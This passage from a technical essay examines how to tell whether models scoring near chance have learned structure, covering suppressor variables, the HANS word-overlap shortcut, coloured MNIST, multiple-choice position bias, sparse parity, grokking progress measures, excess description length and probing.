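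If Mapstone and colleagues held out a fifth of the UK Biobank data, as in their simulations, the coronary test set had 1,600 people, and the standard error of a chance AUC was about 0.014. The models could have had a true AUC of 0.51 and still looked no better than chance, but probably not 0.56. Even a true AUC of exactly 0.5 would show only that these fitted models were useless for prediction, because another model or a larger training set might give better predictions from the same genes.

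Accuracy is a particularly weak tool for detecting small effects. Neuroscientists often train a classifier on activity in a brain region and, if its accuracy is significantly above chance, conclude that the region carries information about something such as voices. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) simulated 40 samples with 23 measurements each and found that such tests detected real differences less often than tests that compare the groups' averages directly. This is partly because accuracy on 40 samples can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points. For large samples, they calculated that a standard linear classifier, trained on half the data and tested on the other half, needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as a classical test of averages.

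*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) is more favourable to accuracy. It shows that, in a simple setting, the power of an accuracy test improves with more data at the best possible rate, so the loss is a constant factor that matters mainly when samples are small or signals are weak. However, a test of averages can establish only that the groups differ, not that a particular model has learned the difference.

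### Inputs that only cancel noise

A more serious objection is that an input can be important to an accurate model and have no relationship with the label, which makes it unclear what counts as a "right" input. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two channels of a brain recording. The first, $x_1$, contains the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat. The second, $x_2$, contains only that interference. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal perfectly, so the best linear model gives the channels weights of 1 and -1. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input.

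Let the label be +1 or -1 with equal probability, and let the noise be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs $x_1-x_2$, which always equals the label.

| | $x_1$ (signal plus noise) | $x_2$ (noise alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from this input alone | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 10 | 8 |
| Permutation importance, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.36 |
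| Fall in accuracy after retraining without it | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The SHAP values here follow the SHAP software's default. Both kinds of measure give $x_2$ substantial credit, so switching to a performance-dependent measure doesn't help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Permutation importance and SHAP both credit the suppressor whenever that correlation is not zero. The suppressor's weight can also be larger than the informative input's. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel that contains no information about the label as to the informative one.

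*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations with several other explanation methods. It notes, however, that the practical importance of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real outcome.

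Whether this is an error depends on the claim. In the table, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.69 without $x_2$, so permutation importance is correct that $x_2$ helps prediction. It is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that $x_2$ is itself related to the label, which is how Wilming and colleagues think people usually understand "important". Suppressors had little opportunity to appear in the gene simulations, where Hits@K counts only causes as correct, because no input recorded noise that obscured a causative gene. Real genetic data may include such inputs, so high Hits@K in simulation does not guarantee that the top genes in a real study are causes.

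Some measures give the suppressor a value of zero. The activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues recommend, is the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, the output equals the label, which is unrelated to the noise, so the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But this works because the model is accurate. The pattern is performance-agnostic, so for a classifier near chance it shows which inputs vary with a mostly wrong output. In the example with 999 noise inputs, each noise input would get a pattern value roughly proportional to its weight.

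An analyst could instead test each input's association with the label and distrust any important input that has none. That would catch $x_2$, but it would also reject both coins in the earlier example where the label is 1 when the coins differ, because neither coin is associated with the label on its own. Wilming and colleagues limited their analysis to a linear problem and left interactions like this for future work. Both kinds of input would have high permutation importance and no association with the label, so telling them apart requires looking at the inputs together or knowing how the data arose.

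## Can a model score at chance because it follows a wrong rule?

A model can score at chance without guessing. It may follow a learned rule that works on its training data but is right only half the time on the test. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" but not "The judge paid the actor". Researchers often train models for this task on MNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

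McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such models were using a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This word-overlap rule gets the first hypothesis about the judge right and the second wrong.

### The HANS test

To find out, they built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. The pairs come from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs each, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the templates. Ten templates test overlap in any order, and the other twenty test two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept,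 the actor ran". HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

A model that follows the overlap rule answers "entailment" to every pair and is right on exactly half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT, which was then one of the best language models, and three older designs. The HANS columns below show each model's results averaged over the three versions of the rule.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, overall |
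|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 98.7% | 2.0% | 50.3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 99.0% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical parse) | 67% | 95.0% | 6.3% | 50.7% |
| BERT | 84% | 97.3% | 12.0% | 54.7% |

The overall column alone is consistent with guessing, but a guessing model would get about 50% on both the entailment pairs and the others. Crowd workers also did about equally well on both, getting 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others right. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

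Every pair in HANS has full overlap, so a model that follows the overlap rule gives the same answers on HANS as one that always answers "entailment". The MNLI scores rule out the constant model, which would be right on only about a third of MNLI pairs. Shuffling the hypotheses among the HANS pairs would also separate the two. Most pairs would lose their overlap, so the rule-follower would switch nearly all its answers to non-entailment, while the constant model would switch none. Permutation importance would miss this difference because the rule-follower's accuracy would be about 50% both before and after the shuffle.

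BERT did not follow the rule in every case. It rejected 39% of false hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" after "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", but none that swapped subject and object. When a premise begins with a word such as "if" or "unless", neither of its clauses has to be true. BERT rejected the clause after that word as a hypothesis about half the time, but never rejected the main clause.

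The rule is not a valid rule of inference, but it describes a regularity in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it holds for 89% of them. Of the exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle these with a second shortcut. A model that scores near chance on HANS can therefore have learned structure in the sense used here, though not the structure its developers wanted.

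The training data seems more responsible than the design of the models. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in both halves. Some of this came from learning the templates. When they left sentences like "The authors were supported by the tourists" out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on true hypotheses of that kind fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the data still contained many false hypotheses after passive premises. Part of the improvement carried over to new kinds of sentence, since the extra training also raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on a separate set of short comparisons with false hypotheses.

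Later language models do better on HANS, but some need worked examples to do so. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions in *Lost in Inference*. All six did rather poorly when they received only the question. One worked example improved accuracy significantly, the gains levelled off at around ten examples, and larger models did better. The poor results without examples are not clear evidence that the models followed the overlap rule, because the models had to answer by choosing a letter. A model that always chose the same letter would also score 50% if the letters kept the same meaning throughout.

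Newer tests show signs of the same shortcut. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) reports that models often wrongly answered "yes" to simple problems, possibly because of overlap. Some HANS templates are also difficult for people. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that language models have similar trouble with these sentences, and the best model it tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. A model's error on such a sentence may therefore come from misreading the grammar rather than matching words.

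### Accuracy below chance

In HANS, the wrong rule gives the right answer half the time. On a test where the rule is wrong more than half the time, a model that follows it scores below chance. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built such a test from MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then reversed a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured every image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training group and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

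| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization is Arjovsky and colleagues' method for discouraging a network from using relationships that differ between training groups. The network with standard training did much worse than guessing. It was wrong on 82.9% of test images, and colour pointed to the wrong label in about 90%, so both were wrong in at least about 73%. Because there were only two possible labels, the network's answer must have matched the colour in all those cases. This can be worked out from accuracy alone because they had set how often colour would point to the wrong label.

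Accuracy at chance does not show that a model follows a wrong rule. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an informal reproduction on GitHub, describes a common failure in which the network gives the same output for every image and stays at 50% in all environments, the same score as guessing. But when two labels are equally common, neither a constant answer nor guessing can produce an accuracy of 17.1% on a large test set, so the answers must carry information about the labels. Reversing them all would give an accuracy of 82.9%, higher than the 73.0% of the network that saw only grey images.

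An untrained network might happen to respond to colour in the wrong direction, so low accuracy alone does not show that training created the relationship. Here the training accuracy and the repeated runs show that it did. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the network ten times, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If the direction were accidental, it would have varied between runs.

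When some answers are rarely or never correct, below-chance accuracy is also weaker evidence that a model's outputs vary with the labels. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested inference models on 188 sentence pairs whose correct label was always entailment or contradiction. One model, DeBERTa, answered "neutral" every time and scored 0%. A model that always gives the same answer can score as low as the frequency of the rarest answer, so accuracy must be below that frequency by more than sampling error to show that the outputs vary with the labels.

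The same caution applies to the non-entailment half of HANS, where every pair has the same correct answer. McCoy and colleagues describe BERT's 12% accuracy there as far below the 50% expected by chance, but on its own that figure shows only a strong tendency to answer "entailment".

### The order of the options

Current language models can follow a simpler wrong rule in multiple-choice tests by favouring an option for its letter or its place in the list. If the options are in random order, a model that always picks A scores 25% on a four-option test, the same as guessing.

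Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this preference with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They asked every question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. A model that always picked A would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The table gives the gap for four of their eight models, with zero or five examples in the prompt, and with or without an instruction to reason before answering.

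| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had by far the largest gap, but only after it had seen five examples, so the preference depends on the prompt as well as the model. The larger models were much steadier in English, though GPT-5.2's gap rose to 20.8 points in Chinese even with reasoning. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering had almost no position bias. A small gap may not reflect a position preference, because the gap is the best accuracy minus the worst, and random variation alone makes that positive.

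This gap is a performance-dependent measure, but reordering can also measure the preference without an answer key. Suppose we ask each question four times and move every option along one place each time, so that each option appears once at every letter. A model guided only by the content of the options will choose the same text all four times, and so choose each letter once, whether or not the text is correct. Three models with the same accuracy then look quite different:

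| Model | Accuracy | Share of answers that are A | Questions with the same text chosen all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks a letter at random | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Sticks to one text, unrelated to the correct answer | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The last two columns are performance-agnostic, and together they distinguish three models that accuracy cannot. Such measures are especially useful when there is no answer key. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, treats reordering the options as the only workable way to correct order bias when researchers can see only a model's text responses. Full reordering takes a lot of compute, and *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method that takes less, PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from 5% of the data.

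A label-free check in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that models' choices on questions from the American law school admission test did not depart significantly from an even spread across the letters A to E. Shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones, but gains and losses roughly balanced. The study concludes that the small models were responding randomly rather than according to position. But a model that reacted to the order differently on each question could also show balanced changes. Asking the same questions twice in the same order would show how much of the change was random.

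A model that clearly prefers A could be following either of two rules, favouring the letter or favouring the first place in the list, because A is normally both. *GYROval* describes a dispute over which matters more. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but noted that its design could not distinguish avoiding the letter from avoiding the last place. Li and colleagues also kept the letters in alphabetical order. Labelling the options D, C, B, A from top to bottom would separate the two rules.

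### Naming an input and naming a rule

An input attribution can narrow the search for a model's rule by showing which words or pixels affect the output, but different rules can use the same inputs to the same extent. Suppose a premise and a hypothesis each mention either a doctor or a lawyer, independently and with equal probability. One model applies a small version of the overlap rule, outputting 1 if both sentences mention the same person and 0 otherwise. Another ignores overlap and outputs the fraction of the two sentences that mention a doctor.

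When both sentences mention a doctor, both models output 1. Each model's average output is 0.5, and SHAP gives each word +0.25 in both models. Mean absolute SHAP over all cases is also 0.25 for each word in both models. But if we replace "doctor" with "lawyer" in both sentences, the first model still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The attributions correctly show which words each model uses, but not the relation between the words. An analyst could find the difference by comparing the signs of the SHAP values across many cases, but would first need to think to look for overlap.

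What an attribution can show also depends on how the analyst divides the input. In the coloured digits, the same pixels carry both colour and shape, so a map of important pixels might highlight a digit's strokes whether the network used their colour or their shape. Treating colour and shape as separate inputs would solve this, but the analyst would have to suspect beforehand that the network uses colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) separated them by training some networks on only the grey digit and others on only the colour.

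In the three cases above, evidence other than attributions identified the rule:

| Case | What an attribution could mark | What identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | Words in both sentences | Accuracy split by correct label among pairs with full overlap, together with good accuracy on MNLI |
| Coloured digits | Pixels of the digit | A test set in which the colour cue was reversed |
| Multiple choice | Option letters or text | Moving the options while keeping the question the same |

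Splitting the score is the easiest of these methods, because it needs only existing predictions, correct answers and a suitable way to group the cases. But the groups may differ in more than one respect. In HANS, the non-entailment pairs also use different sentence structures from the entailment pairs, and those structures might be harder for other reasons. A controlled change to the input is better evidence that the model uses a particular feature, provided nothing else relevant changes. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier test of this kind that added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which reduces word overlap without changing the correct answer.

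*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines both methods and automates the search for rules. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes possible shortcuts as short computer expressions, each of which is true or false for any given text. *UNMASK* then uses statistical tests to select the expressions associated with a label in the training data. For instance, "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, but this doesn't show that BERT uses the word. The next step checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often when the feature is present but that label is wrong. Finally, a language model edits the text to remove the feature while keeping the meaning, and *UNMASK* measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label.

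This last measurement, which is performance-agnostic, confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate features and that RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. The confirmed features included forms of word overlap and negation. In sentiment classification, it found no candidate features that the models used. Retraining to reduce dependence on the confirmed features raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points, which supports the diagnosis.

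When a text contains several suspected features, Ravuru and Srivastava normally remove them together, so a change in the output may not be due to any single one. The search can also confirm only rules that the language model proposes, and a classifier may be following another.

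## What can a network learn before its accuracy rises?

Partway through training, a network may have learned part of the right rule even though its answers are still no better than guesses. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they know the rule that determines the labels and can compare the network's weights at different stages of training.

### Sparse parity

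The earlier example in which the label is 1 when two coins differ is the smallest case of a task called parity. In the general version, each case is a string of $n$ bits, each +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of $k$ of them:

$$y = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of relevant bits, and the parity is sparse if $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Someone who knows two of three relevant bits but not the third can only guess the label, so finding part of $S$ does not raise a network's accuracy.

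Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained ordinary neural networks on this task, for example with $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, which gives 19,600 possible sets $S$. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. On small problems, the number of training steps before the rise grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$.

One explanation would be that training changes the weights more or less at random until it stumbles on the right set. A network late in the plateau would then be no closer to the solution than a new one. Barak and colleagues concluded instead that training steadily strengthens the weights on the relevant bits. Their progress measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

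$$\rho_t = \max_j\,|w_{t,j} - w_{0,j}|$$

where $w_{t,j}$ is weight $j$ after $t$ steps. It rose during the plateau, while accuracy and loss barely moved.

A single neuron shows where the steady movement comes from. Suppose it has five input bits, each +1 or −1 and each with a weight of 1, and outputs their sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It is active when at least three bits are +1, which happens for 16 of the 32 possible strings. Let the label be $y = x_1x_2$, and suppose training rewards agreement between the neuron's output and the label. Each training step then changes the weight of bit $i$ in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i$ over all 32 strings, counting those that leave the neuron inactive as zero.

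For the relevant bit $x_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is +1 in 11 of the 16 active cases and -1 in 5, so the average is (11 - 5)/32 = 0.1875. For the irrelevant bit $x_3$, the product is $x_1x_2x_3$, which is +1 in 7 active cases and -1 in 9, so the average is (7 - 9)/32 = -0.0625. The relevant weights therefore grow while the irrelevant ones shrink a little, even though neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own.

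This difference in weights does not affect the neuron's accuracy. Flipping every bit of a string leaves the label $x_1x_2$ unchanged, but the neuron is active for only one of the two strings. If we predict +1 when it is active and -1 when it is not, exactly one of the two predictions is right, however large the relevant weights become. A network has to combine several neurons before the difference in weights can raise its accuracy.

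The same calculation for a neuron with 51 bits shows why the plateau is longer when more bits are relevant:

| Relevant bits | Average push on a relevant weight | Average push on an irrelevant weight | Examples until the relevant push equals one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.001 | about 160 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00007 | about 380,000 |

Individual examples push each weight up or down by chance, and the average push has to accumulate until it exceeds this variation. With two relevant bits, the average pushes on a relevant weight add up to about 6 in absolute size after 100 examples, when the chance variation is about 7. After 10,000 examples, they add up to about 560, and the variation is about 70. The total average push grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number, as long as the weights have not yet changed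 enough to alter when the neuron is active.

The progress measure $\rho_t$ is performance-agnostic because calculating it requires only two sets of weights. But its value also depends on the size of the training steps, and some weights will drift even if the labels are random. The measure indicates progress on parity because the theory predicts which weights should grow and how fast.

### Modular addition

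The best-known example of late success is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in current language models, to add on a clock with 113 positions. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

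The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In these experiments, it depended on limited data and on regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

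To find out what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock does with hours, and adds the angles. It repeats this at five speeds, or frequencies, so that moving up by one turns the hand by $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of five waves:

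$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always have a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. But a wrong answer with a cosine near 1 at one frequency usually has a much lower cosine at another. If all five weights $\alpha_k$ are 1, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

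Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the part of the last hidden layer's activity that carries those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

They then applied similar removals to the network at earlier stages of training. For every pair of numbers, the network produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The scores for any one answer form a grid with a row for each $a$ and a column for each $b$, and a Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves. To calculate the restricted loss, the analyst keeps only the constant term and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, turns them back into scores and calculates the loss against the correct answers.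 A low restricted loss means that these waves alone are enough to answer well.

To calculate the excluded loss, the analyst instead removes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. This should disable the circular method of addition but do little damage to memorised answers, because storing an arbitrary answer for each pair takes waves of many frequencies. A rising excluded loss therefore shows that the network increasingly relies on the circular method for pairs it had previously memorised.

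| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Nanda and colleagues call the three phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Most of the circuit forms in the second phase, while the ordinary losses hardly change. The test loss drops only in the third phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers.

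A rough calculation shows how leftover memorisation could keep a working circuit from raising accuracy. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 2 points over each of the other 112, and memorisation adds random amounts to all 113 scores on a test pair. With the same circuit, the correct answer comes first only about 4% of the time if those amounts have a standard deviation of 3, about 31% if it is 1, and about 91% if it is 0.5.

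### Scoring an altered network

Both of these losses are performance-dependent, yet they reveal structure that the accuracy of the whole network does not show. When a model's accuracy is near chance, its useful and harmful parts can cancel out in the overall score. Removing one part and scoring the rest can separate them. It also tests whether the remaining part gets the labels right, which a label-free measure does not do.

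The main weakness of the restricted loss is that the analyst has to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier stages. An analyst who stopped training at epoch 5,000 would have to choose among 56 frequencies, which can form about 3.8 million sets of five. Picking the set with the lowest loss would favour sets that scored well by chance, so the analyst would need to confirm the choice on further pairs.

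Two other measures in the experiment don't require the list of frequencies. The first is how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever they are. It rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, at about the same time as accuracy, so it gave little early warning. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly during circuit formation, but weight decay can shrink weights whether or not a useful circuit is forming. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when accuracy will rise, and that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task.

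### Training on random labels

Unlike parity and modular addition, random labels follow no rule, so a neural network can only memorise them, much like the tabular models fitted to noise. It can still learn regularities in the inputs.

A neuron might have two neighbouring pixels as inputs, each with a variance of 1. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, their correlation is 0.9. A coin flip sets the label to +1 or -1. As in the parity example, each case pushes the weights by the label times the input. These pushes average zero, but they are larger in the directions in which the inputs vary more. The variance of the pixels is 1.9 along the direction in which both brighten together, and 0.1 along the direction in which one brightens and the other darkens. After 10,000 cases, the total push is typically about 138 in the first direction and 32 in the second.

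Training on random labels moves the weights about four times as far along the shared brightness of the pixels as along their difference. Whether brightness raises or lowers the neuron's output depends on which random labels were drawn, but the larger movement along brightness will tend to recur with other random labels because it comes from the inputs. If the same network later trains on real labels, it may start with an advantage when those labels depend on brightness, but may not when they depend on the difference between pixels.

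Agreement between separately trained models is hard to interpret as evidence of learning. The same combinations of pixels can matter most to two networks trained on different random labels, even though neither network contains any information about how to label an image. The networks share a regularity of the training inputs, so they have learned structure by the definition used here, but that structure doesn't connect the inputs to the labels.

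### How much did the labels teach?

A recent proposal measures only that connection. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for how much a training set has improved a model's predictions on new cases. It uses log loss in bits, where giving the correct answer a probability of one half costs 1 bit and giving it a probability of one quarter costs 2. The excess description length, or EDL, is

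$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term is the sum of the model's losses on the training cases, each measured just before the model first trains on that case. Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ cases, and $\ell$ is its loss on case $i$. The second term is the average test loss of the final model, $\theta^*$, multiplied by the number of training cases. If the model's loss was much higher when it first saw the training cases than it is on new cases at the end, the model learned something general from the labels.

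If 1,000 training cases have random labels from two equally common classes, a model that always gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per case in both training and testing, so its EDL is 1,000 - 1,000 = 0. Memorising the labels on later passes does not raise the EDL, because the first term counts only the loss on each case when the model first sees it. If memorising makes the model overconfident and raises its test loss to 1.5 bits per case, the EDL falls to 1,000 - 1,500 = -500. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL cannot be negative if no training step makes the model worse on average on new cases, but this kind of overfitting violates that condition.

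An EDL near zero is compatible with the pixel example. Training on random labels changed the weights in a way that reflects the inputs, but it did not improve label prediction, which is all that EDL measures. Donoway and colleagues state that "absorbed" information refers to predictive gains under a particular training procedure, not to information in a model's internal representations.

EDL misses hidden progress when training stops too early. A parity network halfway along its plateau has a loss of about 1 bit per example both during training and on the test set, so its EDL is close to zero even though its relevant weights have grown. Continuing the training would reveal this progress. If networks need about 10,000 fresh examples before their test loss drops abruptly from 1 bit to almost 0, a new network has an EDL of about 10,000 bits. A network that has already trained on 8,000 examples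 needs only 2,000 more, so its EDL from that point on is about 2,000 bits. If training were a random search with no memory, the second network would on average need as many further examples as the first. This test uses the labels but doesn't require the analyst to understand the circuit.

### Networks that are right about one quadrant

Some networks make hidden progress before their accuracy rises, but a network at chance has not necessarily begun to learn. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) describes six very small networks whose task was to say which of four quadrants of a square contains a given point. Their accuracies on 1,000 test points were between 0.243 and 0.258, and each network classified every point of exactly one quadrant correctly. Splitting these results by quadrant might wrongly suggest that each network had learned a quarter of the task.

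The six networks were untrained controls whose weights Bleher set at random. Five assigned every point to the same quadrant. The sixth assigned an area in the upper right corner to the upper left quadrant and everything else to the lower left. Each network's accuracy was the share of test points in the one quadrant it classified correctly. Networks of the same two designs reached accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999 after training.

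Bleher was testing a method for mapping how neurons in a network depend on one another. The method gradually shifts the input until a chosen group of neurons switches off, then tests over 128 inputs whether another neuron's activity changes. If it does, the method links the group to that neuron. Bleher had chosen the weights of two further networks by hand, so the correct map was known in advance. In one of them, separate neurons detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative, and four others combine these signs into quadrants. The first links to appear joined the neuron for the upper right quadrant to the two neurons that detect positive coordinates, as designed.

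Even there, the method did not find that the quadrant neuron depends jointly on both detectors. It tests two neurons as a group only if it has already found a link between them, and it found none between the detectors because switching off one does not change the other.

In the trained networks, where the correct map was unknown, Bleher could only describe the links. The trained networks had many more of them than the handmade ones, but so did some of the untrained ones. The table gives the size of the map for the larger of the two designs, counting its eight internal neurons as well as the links:

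| Quadrant of the inputs | Trained | Untrained, first | Untrained, second | Untrained, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 24 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| Upper left | 220 | 370 | 419 | 8 |
| Lower left | 132 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Lower right | 38 | 10 | 27 | 58 |

Five of the twelve untrained maps are larger than the trained map for the same quadrant, and the largest map in the study comes from an untrained network. Bleher concludes that a map's size does not show that training produced its structure. Like other performance-agnostic measures, the maps show dependence but not its source.

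### Information a network contains and information it uses

A network may contain information about the correct answer that never reaches its output. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier trained to predict something from the activity of the network's internal neurons. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the network may not use it to produce its output. Testing whether it does requires changing the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes.

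Bleher's handmade network classifies every test point correctly, and its four outputs never exceed 6. If we add 10 to the output for the upper right quadrant, that output is always the largest, so the network assigns every point to that quadrant. Its accuracy falls to about 0.25, and it is right about exactly one quadrant, just like the untrained networks. But the internal neurons still compute the signs of both coordinates, so a probe could recover the quadrant of every point, and subtracting the 10 would restore perfect accuracy.

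In the second handmade network, by contrast, some errors occur because the first layer has already lost information. The network has an accuracy of 0.866, and its first layer has only three neurons. The points (1, 0.5) and (2, -0.5) lie in different quadrants but produce exactly the same activity in all three neurons. No probe could tell the points apart from that activity, and neither could the later layers, however they were changed.

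The finished modular addition network contains information that it doesn't use. The weights that represent the input numbers contain six frequencies of appreciable size, but the later layers make significant use of only five. A probe could read the sixth from the network's representation of a number, yet removing any frequency other than the key five from the output did no harm. During circuit formation, by contrast, the key frequencies were already in the output scores, and the rising excluded loss showed that the network was using them to answer the training pairs, although its test accuracy had not yet improved.

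A successful probe can also mislead because the probe itself learns. In the parity task, the input bits completely determine the label, so if an untrained network's first layer preserves those bits, a flexible enough probe could learn parity from them. Its success would then show nothing about the network's training. Using a weaker probe, or comparing the result with that from an untrained network, reduces this risk.

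When a language model fails a task, researchers often need to know whether it lacks the ability or has it but does not show it. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cases can look identical if researchers compare only the models' behavior before further training. Further training may bring out an existing ability with very little data, or the model may have to learn a new one.

EDL can quantify the difference. Suppose two models start at chance on a two-class task and end with a test loss of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first drops from 1 bit to 0.1 after only 10 examples, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second needs 500 examples, so its EDL is 450 bits. The first model learned much less from the labels, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed. But a model with no prior ability can also learn a very simple rule from a handful of examples. Comparing the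 first model with one that could not have met the task in earlier training would help distinguish these explanations.

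## When should the explanation of a weak model be believed?

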